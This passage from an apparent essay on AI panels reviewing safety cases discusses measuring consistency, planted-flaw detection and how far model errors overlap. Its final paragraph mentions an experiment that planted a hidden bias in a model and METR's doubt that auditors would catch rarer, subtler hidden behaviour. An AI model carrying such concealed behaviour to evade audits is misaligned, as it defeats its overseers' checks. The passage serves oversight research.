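The two studies date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced most of those they tested, so the exact figures may have changed. Their results are still a good reason to measure how often a panel's members make the same errors before treating their agreement as confirmation.

### What panels of models make possible

Language models' errors are fairly easy to measure, which gives them a big advantage over human reviewers. Each new instance of a model starts without any memory of earlier verdicts, so researchers can ask for a hundred separate reviews of a safety case and measure how consistent the model is. If it accepts the case 52 times and rejects it 48 times, a single review from that model is close to worthless as a verdict. A hundred acceptances would be less informative, since the model might miss the same flaw every time.

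Researchers can also easily change one thing at a time in what the model reads. Half of the instances could read the developer's explanation of a test result before judging it, while the others see only the result. Or half could be told that an independent assessor has already approved the case. If 80% of those instances accept the case, compared with 40% of the others, the approval clearly influences the model. Running this experiment with human experts would require many people who had never seen the case.

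Researchers need cases with known flaws to find out whether the influence is good or bad. They could introduce one flaw into a copy of an argument, for example by removing bypassed trips from the failure analysis of the invented chemical plant. A model that gives both versions the same verdict and comments has missed the flaw. The test doesn't require knowing the plant's true failure probability.

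Such tests can also be large enough to give precise results. If a model found 210 of 300 planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would be about 65% to 75%. The organisers could also see which flaws each model misses and choose models that have few misses in common. Suppose models A and B each miss 20% of the flaws, and 15% of all the flaws are missed by both. Model C misses 30%, but only 7% are missed by both A and C. C is then a better partner for A than B is, even though C misses more flaws on its own and agrees with A less often.

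A model's detection rate on planted flaws is a fair guide to how well it finds real ones only if the two kinds are similar. Flaws copied from famous accidents may be too easy to find, because the model has probably read the accident reports during training. Invented flaws may be too obvious. METR raised this objection to some evidence in Anthropic's 2025 report. Researchers had planted a hidden bias in a model, and human and AI auditors found it. METR's reviewers were not surprised, since the behaviour it caused was broad, common and easy to trigger. They wanted to know whether the auditors would catch something much rarer or more sophisticated, but the experiment provided little evidence about that.
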